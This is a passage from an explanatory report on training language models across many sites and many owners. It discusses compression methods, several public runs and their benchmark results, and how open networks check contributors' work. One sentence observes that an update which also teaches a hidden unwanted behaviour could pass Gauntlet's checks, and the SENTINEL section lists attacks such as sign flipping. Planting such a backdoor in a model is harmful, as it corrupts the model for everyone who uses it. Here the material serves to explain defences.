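Downloads also grow with the number of sites. With 200 sites, each would have to fetch about 390 gigabytes per round, which takes an hour and three-quarters at 500 megabits per second. In an ordinary all-reduce, each participant transfers about twice the size of the model however many take part. Beyond roughly 290 sites, SparseLoCo's downloads would be larger than those of an all-reduce with no compression. Sarfi and colleagues suggest combining updates on the way, so that a site wouldn't have to download each one separately. But different sites pick different entries to send, so a combined update would be larger than a single site's.

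### Dividing the model itself

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require a full copy of the model at every site. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which rules out home computers. Pipeline parallelism removes the need for a full copy at every site because each machine holds only some of the layers.

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) argued for this approach on behalf of Pluralis Research, which later built Agora. Long pointed out that only neighbours in a pipeline exchange data, so one slow machine doesn't have to hold up all the others. As an example, Long cited a 1.3-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained over 200-megabit-per-second links at about half the normal speed.

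For the run described in section 1, Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each stage to several machines. A small program called a trainer takes a piece of text and chooses one machine in each stage. It passes the intermediate results, or activations, from one machine to the next, then passes the gradients back along the same route. Faster machines get more work, and the trainer skips any that have stopped responding.

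The activations are too large to send as they are. For a text of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token at 32 bits, they total 671 megabits. At 200 megabits per second, the minimum download speed for contributors, one transfer would take 3.4 seconds. A typical machine in the middle of the pipeline needed less than 0.3 seconds to process the same text, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

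Agora reduces these transfers about a hundredfold by restricting what the model can represent. A point in a room needs three coordinates, but two are enough if you already know which sheet of paper it lies on. Similarly, Avraham and colleagues built the model so that, after both machines subtract some parts they already know, each token's 5,120 numbers always lie in a known space with about 51 dimensions. The sender multiplies the activations by a shared matrix *U* to get the 51 coordinates, and the receiver multiplies those by the transpose of *U* to recover the full set. A transfer then takes about 0.03 seconds plus the delay on the line.

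No information is lost in transit, but the restriction limits the model to 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model with the same layout.

Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their weights in agreement. Exchanging all of one layer's weights would take nearly a minute at 200 megabits per second. Agora's machines instead average 5 per cent of their weights in the background every 20 steps, choosing a different 5 per cent each time, so they cover every weight within 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues average weights rather than gradients because weights change slowly, so an average from a few steps ago is still nearly right, while a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it.

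Each machine keeps training while it waits for the group's average. Copying the average would erase that training, so the machine applies it as a correction instead. Suppose a weight was 1.00 when the machine sent it, the group's average was 0.98, and the machine has since trained the weight to 0.97. The machine subtracts the value it sent from the average, which gives −0.02, and adds that to the current value to get 0.95.

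Agora still depends on some reliable machines. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and let contributors join only the five in between. Pluralis's machines also averaged the contributors' weights, because a contributor who left partway through the averaging would have spoiled the result for everyone in that stage.

This kind of division becomes easier as models grow. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the data that machines pass on but roughly quadruples the computation in each layer, which leaves more time to transfer data while the machines compute. If the larger model needs more stages, however, the data for each piece of text has to cross the internet more times.

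### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning already divides into generating attempts and updating the weights (section 1). *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system that keeps all the weight updates in one cluster with its own fast network. Copies of the model on machines elsewhere generate the attempts and send them back, and these machines never need to contact each other. This is pooling in the sense of section 1. Jiang works for Modal, a cloud company that would benefit if customers trained this way.

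The attempts are small, but the remote copies need new weights after each update. Jiang says a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi is 500 gigabytes. Sending that to a site at 500 megabits per second would take more than two hours.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the weights usually change from one version to the next at the precision the remote machines use, because of rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the permitted values near 1 are about 0.0078 apart, so a change of less than 0.0039 normally doesn't change the rounded number. A typical reinforcement-learning step moves a weight by less than a thousandth of that. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy, in which these small changes add up until the rounded value changes.

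The cluster can therefore send only the rounded values that have changed, and each remote site can rebuild exactly the same model. Jiang estimates that this cuts the data a thousandfold, from 500 gigabytes to 500 megabytes, which takes eight seconds to send at 500 megabits per second. The 500-megabyte figure looks optimistic if close to 1 per cent of the weights change, since the new values alone would take up about 5 gigabytes, though sending them would still take only 80 seconds.

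The remote machines don't have to stop for each update either. According to Epoch AI, they often generate attempts with a version of the model that is two to five steps old. Generating attempts takes more GPU time than learning from them, so the remote machines can do much of the work.

However, each remote site still has to hold the whole model, and the model must already be pretrained. Jiang leaves open whether the trick with rounded weights would work in pretraining. It might also fail with Muon, a newer training algorithm that some developers have adopted.

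### What these methods cost

All these methods reduce communication by letting machines work with out-of-date information, which makes training less effective. In SparseLoCo's tests with eight sites, the best loss was 2.70 with 15 inner steps, 2.78 with 50 and 2.82 with 100, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training.

Machines that join partway through have a bigger problem, because the copy of the model they download is out of date by the time it arrives. In Agora, a new machine only receives averages for 400 steps, then processes text for 100 steps without affecting the other machines' weights. At the run's usual speed of about 49 seconds per step, these 500 steps take nearly seven hours, so someone who lends a gaming PC overnight would contribute very little.

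Uneven hardware wastes time as well. DiLoCo allows different sites to use different chips, but the outer step can't run until every site's pseudo-gradient is ready. If one site takes 40 minutes to finish its inner steps and the others take 20, the others are idle half the time unless the slow site does fewer steps.

Agora gives faster machines more work. In tests with a smaller model, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. But all the text has to go through every stage, so the slowest stage limits the whole pipeline. GPUs in the middle stages were busy only 42 to 50 per cent of the time, partly because Pluralis kept spare capacity there in case contributors left. The system processed 63 per cent as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same rated computing speed would. That figure does not measure how much the model learned from the text.

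Adding sites also makes training less efficient, even if the sites are identical and never fail. In the first DiLoCo experiments, perplexity improved only from 15.02 with eight workers to 14.96 with 64, although the 64 workers used eight times as much data and computing. Sarfi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the total amount of training text fixed. The table gives the final loss for their 512-million-parameter model, using the best SparseLoCo setting in each case.

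| Method | 8 sites | 16 sites | 32 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 50 inner steps | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, 50 inner steps | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 inner steps | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |

SparseLoCo does better than DiLoCo, but it also gets worse as the number of sites grows.

DiLoCo seems to raise loss less in larger models. With eight sites, Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 per cent higher than ordinary training's for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two sites, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training for models with at least 2.4 billion parameters. Outer momentum may explain this advantage, since DiLoCo beat ordinary training even at a single site, where there is no communication between sites to save.

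Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. Epoch AI used these results to estimate that eight sites need 1.5 times as many FLOP as one site to train an equally good model. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives about 1.6 times, while their measurements for the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone give about 1.3 times.

Epoch AI suggests a sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites, based on an extrapolation it calls naive. The extrapolation in effect assumes that the penalty grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of sites increases eightfold. Ten thousand is about 8 to the power of 4.4, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. On that assumption, 10,000 sites would achieve as much as about 1,700 sites with no penalty, so adding sites would still be worthwhile. The fitted formula gives a penalty closer to nine, while the trend towards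 smaller losses in larger models suggests a lower one. Charles and colleagues never tested more than eight sites, so their data can't show which estimate is more accurate.

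## What have runs on hardware from many owners achieved?

Covenant-72B, the largest run described here, produced a 72-billion-parameter model on machines that strangers contributed over the internet. At any one time it used about the computing power of 360 H100s, a forty-fifth of that in Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B. Pooling hardware across owners therefore works, but so far only at a scale that one ordinary data centre could match.

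The table estimates the size of the four main pretraining runs in FLOP as 6 × parameters × tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and about four operations in the backward pass.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Who could join | Most hardware at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
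| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Approved contributors | 14 servers (112 H100s) |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with at least eight B200s | 20 participants (at least 160 B200s) |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with a suitable GPU | About 60 contributors' GPUs and 44 of Pluralis's own |

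Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were permissionless runs, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join without the organisers approving them by name.

### INTELLECT and Consilience

With INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect demonstrated that DiLoCo could work between real sites. Lidin and colleagues later tested the model on seven standard benchmarks, and it scored below Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all of them. Meta used about 40 per cent more FLOP to train LLaMA-2-7B, so the lower scores are weak evidence against the method. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computing and came out around the same time.

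Nous Research's Consilience used nearly five times as many FLOP as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, it got 24.2 per cent right, no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from Consilience's first run and described the project as still under way, so this may not be the best model it produced. Nous Research also used a different training algorithm and different data from INTELLECT-1, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of these caused the worse results.

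INTELLECT-2 (2025) pooled machines for reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group used those attempts to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model can't learn from a group with no better or worse answers. This required generating more attempts, so the machines that generated them did about four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no larger reinforcement-learning run of this kind.

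Prime Intellect, which runs both a marketplace and pooled training, went back to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3 (section 1). Epoch AI takes that model's success as a sign that larger decentralised runs will follow, but it could equally mean that a company that can afford a single cluster will prefer to train on one.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company behind the Templar network, let anyone join as a participant, or peer, but each peer needed at least eight B200s (section 5), which ruled out most people.

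Up to 20 peers contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 different peers over the run, based on the identity numbers that peers register on a blockchain. They call this a minimum because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one operator could hold several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 owners.

Lidin and colleagues do not say how many days the run lasted, but their other figures imply about 91 days if the network never stopped. The model went through 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes of computing and, by their account, 70 seconds of communication. The run would have lasted longer if communication took closer to ten minutes per round, as the file sizes in section 5 suggest.

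Dividing 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by 91 days gives an average speed of about 0.06 EFLOPS, roughly a fifth of the theoretical peak of the peers' B200s. (The utilisation of about 94 per cent in section 5 is a share of time, not of speed.) Epoch AI gave a figure of 0.9 EFLOPS for Templar in December 2025, when the network was training this same model. Even at full speed, 160 B200s would reach only about 0.36 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. Unless Epoch AI counted machines that took no part in the run, its figure and the Templar entry in section 4's table both look at least ten times too high.

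On average, 24.4 peers were sending updates, but about three in ten of those updates never reached the model. A few failed the checks described below. Others were surplus because Covenant AI deliberately kept spare peers to replace any that dropped out. The utilisation figure does not account for this unused work.

Changes to the weights normally get smaller as a training run goes on. Around the middle of this run, there were too few peers to reach the token target on time, so Covenant AI extended the schedule by keeping the size of the changes constant for 13,500 inner steps. Later the loss stopped improving, and reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

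Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with two that came from ordinary clusters: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
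| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next sentence) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

On average, Covenant-72B is level with K2 and a little behind LLaMA-2-70B, which took 75 per cent more FLOP to train. This is a good result for a model trained over the internet, but weaker evidence for the method, because the three models differ in much more than where their chips were.

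The biggest difference is probably the data. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Covenant AI trained mostly on DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web text released a year later. Better text alone can make up for a good deal of missing computing. Covenant AI also used higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics, for the final 14 billion tokens, or 1.3 per cent of the total. This last phase raised the model's score on MMLU, the best-known benchmark, from 62.5, which was below both of its rivals, to 67.1, which was above both.

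A fair test would train the same model on the same data in one cluster. Nobody did that at 72 billion parameters, where a second run would have cost about as much as the first, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fully controlled. The small experiments in section 5 are still the best evidence of how the method itself affects model quality.

Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model into a chatbot, outside the network. The chatbot follows instructions much better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B (64.7 on IFEval, against 45.5 and 40.7). On school mathematics it scores 63.9, between LLaMA-2-70B's 52.2 and K2's 79.0. These scores depend heavily on the fine-tuning data, so they are even weaker evidence about pooling.

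### Pluralis-8B

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research made nearly the opposite choice, barring most data-centre GPUs from Pluralis-8B to show that the Agora system didn't need them. A contributor needed 80 gigabytes of system memory, a GPU with 24 gigabytes of its own memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis's own machines did the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps, and then the public could join. In all, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, but Pluralis let in only about 60 at a time. It reached that limit within two days and turned away nearly everyone after that. 612 internet addresses sent 3.3 million requests to join, most of them automatic retries, and 208 of the addresses got in at least once, typically after waiting about six hours.

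The supply of machines did not limit this run, but the training method may have. Each extra machine in a stage holds another copy of the same layers, which can drift away from the other copies, and the machine can fail in the middle of an averaging round. Pluralis decided against adding machines even to its last stage, which was the slowest, because it expected the drift to outweigh the gain in speed. Many more volunteers would not have made the run proportionally faster.

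Many of the contributors were probably running servers, which some may have rented. Just over half of the machines had a consumer gaming card, either an RTX 4090 or a 5090. The rest had professional cards, including the L40S, a data-centre model found in 35 per cent of the machines by the end. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming PC has.

Together, the GPUs had a rated speed of about 40 PFLOPS, equal to 40 H100s. Pluralis seems to have supplied more than half of that. Its eight machines in the first stage and 16 in the last had a speed of half a PFLOPS each. If the 20 machines it kept in the middle stages had the same cards, Pluralis supplied about 22 PFLOPS and the public about 18.

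Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP of computing, a fifth more than the formula gives. The formula leaves out attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That omission could account for much of the difference.

#### How good is 63 per cent?

At its steady pace, the run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations the GPUs could in theory perform. This second figure is 63 per cent of that for a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison mentioned in section 5. About 26 H100s in one building would have matched the whole network's speed. At that cluster's speed, the 500 billion tokens would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost around $43,000 at the average price on SF Compute's home page in May. A middle-sized EuroHPC award would have covered this training twice.

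Dividing by rated speed makes the comparison fair to Pluralis, which used slower cards, but the comparison uses the run's steady pace. The average over the full 40 days was about 145,000 tokens per second, 15 per cent lower, because of a slow start and two drops. One drop came when a middle stage lost many machines at once, and the other when too few of the programs that feed text into the pipeline were running.

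A card's rated speed did not reliably predict how much it contributed. L40S machines processed 108 batches a minute on average, while machines with the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated about 40 per cent faster, processed 95. Machines with the longest network delays processed about 40 per cent less than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no visible difference.

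To assess quality, Avraham and colleagues compare the training loss with that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run had a slightly lower loss, and it stopped after 27,000 steps, less than halfway. Because it used the same compressed model and the same partial averaging of weights, the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines, which was small. It does not show how much better an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have been.

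Pluralis-8B also stopped early, at step 60,000 of a learning-rate schedule that ran to 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens. The learning rate, which scales the changes to the model's weights, was still at about 63 per cent of its maximum. Models usually improve noticeably as the rate approaches zero, so the final loss of 2.41 is probably worse than the same network could have reached with more training.

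The run handled departures well. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when a large group left together around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Averaging was less reliable, as contributors often failed to get back a quarter of the averaged weights because data from one of Pluralis's four averaging machines in the stage hadn't arrived in time. In a separate experiment with a model of about one billion parameters, training clearly slowed when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed a round, and sped up again after the faulty machines were gone. For this reason, an Agora machine shuts itself down after failing two rounds out of three.

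### How open runs check strangers' work

A contributor who is paid for computing has a reason to fake the work, and a hostile one could try to ruin the model. Repeating everyone's calculations would catch both but take twice as much hardware. Covenant AI and Pluralis use checks that need less, and their checks differ because Covenant AI's contributors send different things from Pluralis's.

Covenant's peers each train a whole copy of the model and send a compressed pseudo-gradient, so a system called Gauntlet can test whether an update improves the model. In each round, a program called a validator picks some of the peers and measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying one peer's update. The fall in the loss is that peer's score.

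A peer could also earn a good score by copying someone else's update, so Gauntlet gives each peer its own text to train on and compares how much the peer's update lowers the loss on that text and on other text. If the loss falls by 0.010 on the assigned text and by 0.005 on other text, the peer has evidently trained on what it was given. If the numbers are reversed, it probably hasn't, and its score is negative.

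The validator tests only some peers each round and keeps a long-term ranking, so one lucky or unlucky sample has little effect. It also runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether its copy of the model is up to date. Before averaging, Gauntlet scales each update by the typical update size to stop any single peer from dominating the result.

Gauntlet rewards updates that lower the model's loss on ordinary text. An update that did this while also teaching the model a hidden unwanted behavior could pass, and the benchmarks above wouldn't reveal the behavior either.

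Agora can't use this test directly, because a Pluralis contributor holds only a few layers and sends intermediate results that mean nothing by themselves. Pluralis relies mainly on controlling who can join. A service called the Authorizer checks a machine's hardware and connection, verifies that it is running an unmodified copy of the software, and assigns it to the stage that most needs help. It then issues a signed pass that soon expires. When two machines connect, they check each other's passes, so the Authorizer doesn't have to take part in every exchange. To remove someone, Pluralis stops renewing their pass.

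Anyone may apply to join, but Pluralis alone sets the rules and can change them during a run. Avraham and colleagues state that the run was not decentralised and needed specific Pluralis machines. The software check happens when a machine joins, so passing it doesn't prove that the numbers the machine sends later are correct.

Other work at Pluralis addresses that problem. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifier machines between the stages of a pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average, *m*, of the results that pass through it:

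- new *m* = β × old *m* + (1 − β) × the average of the latest results

The constant β is just below 1, so *m* changes slowly. The verifier measures how far each machine's result is from *m* and compares that distance with the usual spread. Suppose a quarter of honest results have a distance below 0.8, half are below 1.0 and three-quarters are below 1.2, so the middle half spans 0.4. With the standard multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any result whose distance differs from 1.0 by at least 0.6. It would flag a distance of 1.7 but not 1.5. The system adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1 per cent.

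One bad result can make the results of honest machines further down the pipeline look wrong too, so a verifier that finds one signals later verifiers to ignore the resulting anomalies. A machine is removed after five violations, or immediately if its result is extremely far off, but it can clear old violations by completing 100 steps without a new one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against more than 75 attack set-ups, such as sending random numbers, flipping signs or reusing old results, on models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 machines. It reliably caught the damaging attacks. It missed some weak ones, but those barely affected the model. The guarantees depend on generous conditions: the verifiers and the first and last stages are trustworthy, fewer than half the machines in any stage are hostile, and everyone is honest during a warm-up period. An operator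 like Pluralis can meet most of these conditions by running the verifiers and the first and last stages itself, as it did with those two stages for Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues don't list SENTINEL among the protections in the public run.

### What contributors are paid or own

Covenant's peers earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO, and Gauntlet's scores help determine which peers earn them. Lidin and colleagues do not say how much the peers received, so it is unclear whether training the model cost more or less than it would have on a rented cluster. The peers have no special ownership of the model, which Covenant AI released under a licence that lets anyone use it.

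Releasing a model openly makes it hard to pay contributors from its earnings, because customers won't pay much for something they can download. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the finished model inside the network. Each contributor would hold only some of the layers, outsiders would pay to use the whole model, and the contributors would share the income.

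A cheat could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. To prevent this, the network regularly changes the weights in ways that cancel out across the stages. For example, a toy model might have two stages that multiply by 3 and by 2, for a total of 6. The network multiplies the first number by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 15 and 0.4, which still make 6. Later it does the same with 0.1, giving 1.5 and 4. Someone who copied the first stage before the second change and the second stage after it has 15 and 4, which make 60 instead of 6, so the stolen model is useless. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers.

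In tests on two models of about one billion parameters or fewer, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output. Making one every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3 per cent. A thief who tried to repair a mismatched copy by further training needed at least 60 per cent of the tokens required to train from scratch. The scheme is clever, but there is no income for it to protect until somebody trains a model that people want to pay for.

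It also protects the model only from the contributors. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, and that was true of everyone who joined Pluralis-8B from outside. But Pluralis itself had machines in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of their weights, so it could have assembled the whole model at any time. The contributors got a score, a place on a public ranking and thanks in the paper, which mentions no payment or share in the model.

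### Does DiLoCoX-107B hold the size record?

In March 2026, shortly after Covenant-72B appeared, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a larger model in 2025. The model, DiLoCoX-107B, has 107 billion parameters, 48 per cent more than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs called it the largest decentralised AI model on record.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism so that no machine had to hold the whole model. The reported count of 107 billion parameters is correct, and it was a real advance for that kind of software. The researchers worked at 0G and at a software subsidiary of China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator.

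The press release describes training over ordinary internet connections. However, 0G's *DiLoCoX*, a longer account on the company's website, reports that the test used 20 identical servers, each with eight NVIDIA A800 chips, and a program that slowed the links between them to 1 gigabit per second. It mentions no outside owners. Because the servers were identical and their network was artificially slowed, they were most likely in one place and under one owner's control. If so, the run did not pool hardware in the sense of section 1.

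The run was also very short. The model trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words, and 0G calls this a proof of concept. 0G doesn't report the batch size or how many days the run took. Assuming a generous million tokens per step, the run would have processed 4 billion tokens, which would take 12 days at the reported speed of 3,728 tokens per second. Training would then have used about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for Pluralis-8B and less than a hundredth of that used for Covenant-72B. The same servers would have needed more than nine years to train on as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

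DiLoCoX's headline result is a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary data-parallel training, which processed only 10 tokens per second over the same slow link. A more useful comparison is with the rated speed of the 160 chips, about 50 PFLOPS. DiLoCoX used roughly 5 per cent of that. At the 30 per cent that Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre, the same chips would train six times as fast.

0G reports a final loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training, so the perplexity was about a third higher. Qi and colleagues call this drop in quality negligible. Both losses are poor for a model of this size, as expected after so little training.

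Covenant-72B therefore held the record for a model fully trained on hardware from many owners when 0G Labs made its claim. At the same time, 0G Labs announced that it had begun retraining DiLoCoX-107B in public and would release the weights. According to 0G's longer account, the new run would also be open to the community. That would make it a much better test than the original.

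## Who combines whole clusters for one large run?

Companies with several large clusters already train single models across them. Since Llama 4, Meta has run training jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. By comparison, Covenant-72B, the largest run in section 6, used about 160 chips at a time. In the best-documented cases, one organisation controls all the sites, so it can choose the links between them, install the same software everywhere and keep other users off the machines.

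| Who ran it | Hardware | Distance | Link between sites | Reported cost of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, since Llama 4 | More than 100,000 GPUs | Buildings in one region | A third to an eighth of full speed | No figure, but "high GPU utilization" |
| Google, 2026 | Eight groups of chips | Four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Almost none in speed |
| Core Automation, 2026 | Two sites | 14,500 km | 25 gigabits per second | – |
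| Shanghai AI Laboratory and partners | Up to 10,112 chips in nine clusters | – | 10 to 25 gigabits per second | About 6 per cent of the time |
| China Telecom (test) | 1,024 GPUs | 120 km | – | – |
| CENI, a Chinese research network (test) | – | About 2,000 km | Probably about 100 gigabits per second | 2 per cent |

An organisation that joins clusters can either build links fast enough for ordinary training or change the training to work over slower links. Meta has built fast links, and Google has tried both approaches.

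### Linking buildings with fibre

Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and used ordinary data parallelism between groups in different data centres. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings in the same way, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis identifies two regions where Google has large data centres close together, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. Three of the sites are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Being this close makes joint training convenient but doesn't prove that any one run has used all four. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google also introduced Virgo in 2026, a network meant to make a whole campus work as a single system.

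Microsoft has confirmed that it has a network for training across data centres, but has given less detail about the runs. It advertises up to 400 terabits per second between its AI data centres and says customers can use several regions for one job. OpenAI, which relied heavily on Microsoft's data centres, has said it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

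Meta has published the most detail. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work. Tensor parallelism stays inside a zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings, where the links are slowest. Those links can carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic the chips could send at full speed. But data parallelism uses them less often than the other two methods would, and one layer's gradients can travel while the chips calculate the next layer's.

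Meta's 100,000-GPU jobs are good evidence that a training run can span neighbouring buildings, but not that it can span a continent. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic crosses between buildings. The slowest 1 per cent of messages take at least 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 inside one. Light travels a kilometre of fibre in about 5 microseconds, so if distance caused all of the extra 45 microseconds, the cable would be about nine kilometres long.

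Meta wants to go further, because it expects future models to need millions of GPUs and no single location to have enough electricity for them. To study longer distances, its engineers connected clusters of H100s through up to 500 kilometres of fibre on spools. To imitate scarce bandwidth, they left only 16, eight or four of the 48 links between two clusters in use. They also simulated jobs with 100,000 GPUs.

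These experiments suggest that the best way to divide a model over a long link depends on the model. Traffic from data parallelism grows with the number of weights, while traffic from pipeline parallelism grows with the amount of text. Data parallelism worked better over the long link for a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it has many more weights for the same amount of computing. Pipeline parallelism therefore becomes better as the number of experts grows.

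Li, Golden and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best combination of these choices and the network settings. In tests and simulations, training with the combinations it found was up to 65 per cent faster than with Meta's production configuration, and 16 to 38 per cent faster than with the best earlier method. They considered only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, which rules out DiLoCo, because other methods could make it harder for the model's developers to find the cause of a problem.

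### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In DiLoCo, the sites still wait for each other at every outer step (section 5), so one broken cluster can hold up the rest. In April 2026 Google presented a version without this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). This version divides the hardware into "learners", groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model. A central program called the syncer combines their work and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

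1. Each learner trains on its own data and reports after every step how many steps and tokens it has completed.
2. The model has 24 fragments. At each step the syncer collects one of them from the learners that are ready, so it gets through the whole model every 24 steps.
3. The syncer needs only a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of the experiments. If it has time to spare, it waits up to about one step for more.
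4. It combines the versions it has received, makes an outer step and sends out the new fragment. The learners have kept training in the meantime, and they replace their own version when the new one arrives.

Each learner's influence on the result is weighted by the number of tokens it has processed since the last update times its average number of tokens per step. Suppose learner A has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Learner B is equally large but slower, and has processed 12 million in 12 steps. Both average a million tokens per step, so A counts twice as much as B. Learner C has lost half its chips and has processed 12 million tokens in 24 steps. It averages only half a million tokens per step, so A counts four times as much as C.

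The syncer also has to correct the length of the averaged update, which shrinks as the number of learners grows because their updates point in almost unrelated directions. Two updates of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and 16 such updates have an average of length 0.25. Google's method averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the length at 1 in both cases. With 16 learners and a model of 2 billion parameters, it raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

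After a short interruption, a learner continues and receives new fragments over the following steps. If it has lost its data, it copies the weights and the rest of the training state from a healthy learner, which keeps training. Fragments that arrive during the copying are stored and applied afterwards, so the learner is up to date when it rejoins.

#### What Google simulated

In simulations reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second between sites, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. It also keeps 88 per cent of the hardware's time useful in simulation, compared with 27 per cent.

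The two bandwidth figures are for a model of 5 billion parameters trained at eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95 per cent of the time. The larger figure is about 236 times the smaller. Sending one of 24 fragments per step accounts for a factor of 24, and storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from letting each transfer overlap with two training steps. If each step took five seconds, the figures would fall to 0.17 and 40 gigabits per second.

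The simulation of useful work assumes 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 26 seconds. The 27 per cent is for a system that can't continue with some of its chips missing. A fairer comparison is Google's existing software, which can continue and achieves 58 per cent in the same simulation. With 150,000 chips, closer to the size of Meta's largest jobs, the gap narrows to 98 per cent against 88.

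Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested how such failures affect a model by training real models on at most a few thousand chips and removing learners according to the simulation. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored an average of 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. By the formula in section 6, that run used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, half as many as INTELLECT-1. The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

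#### What Google ran

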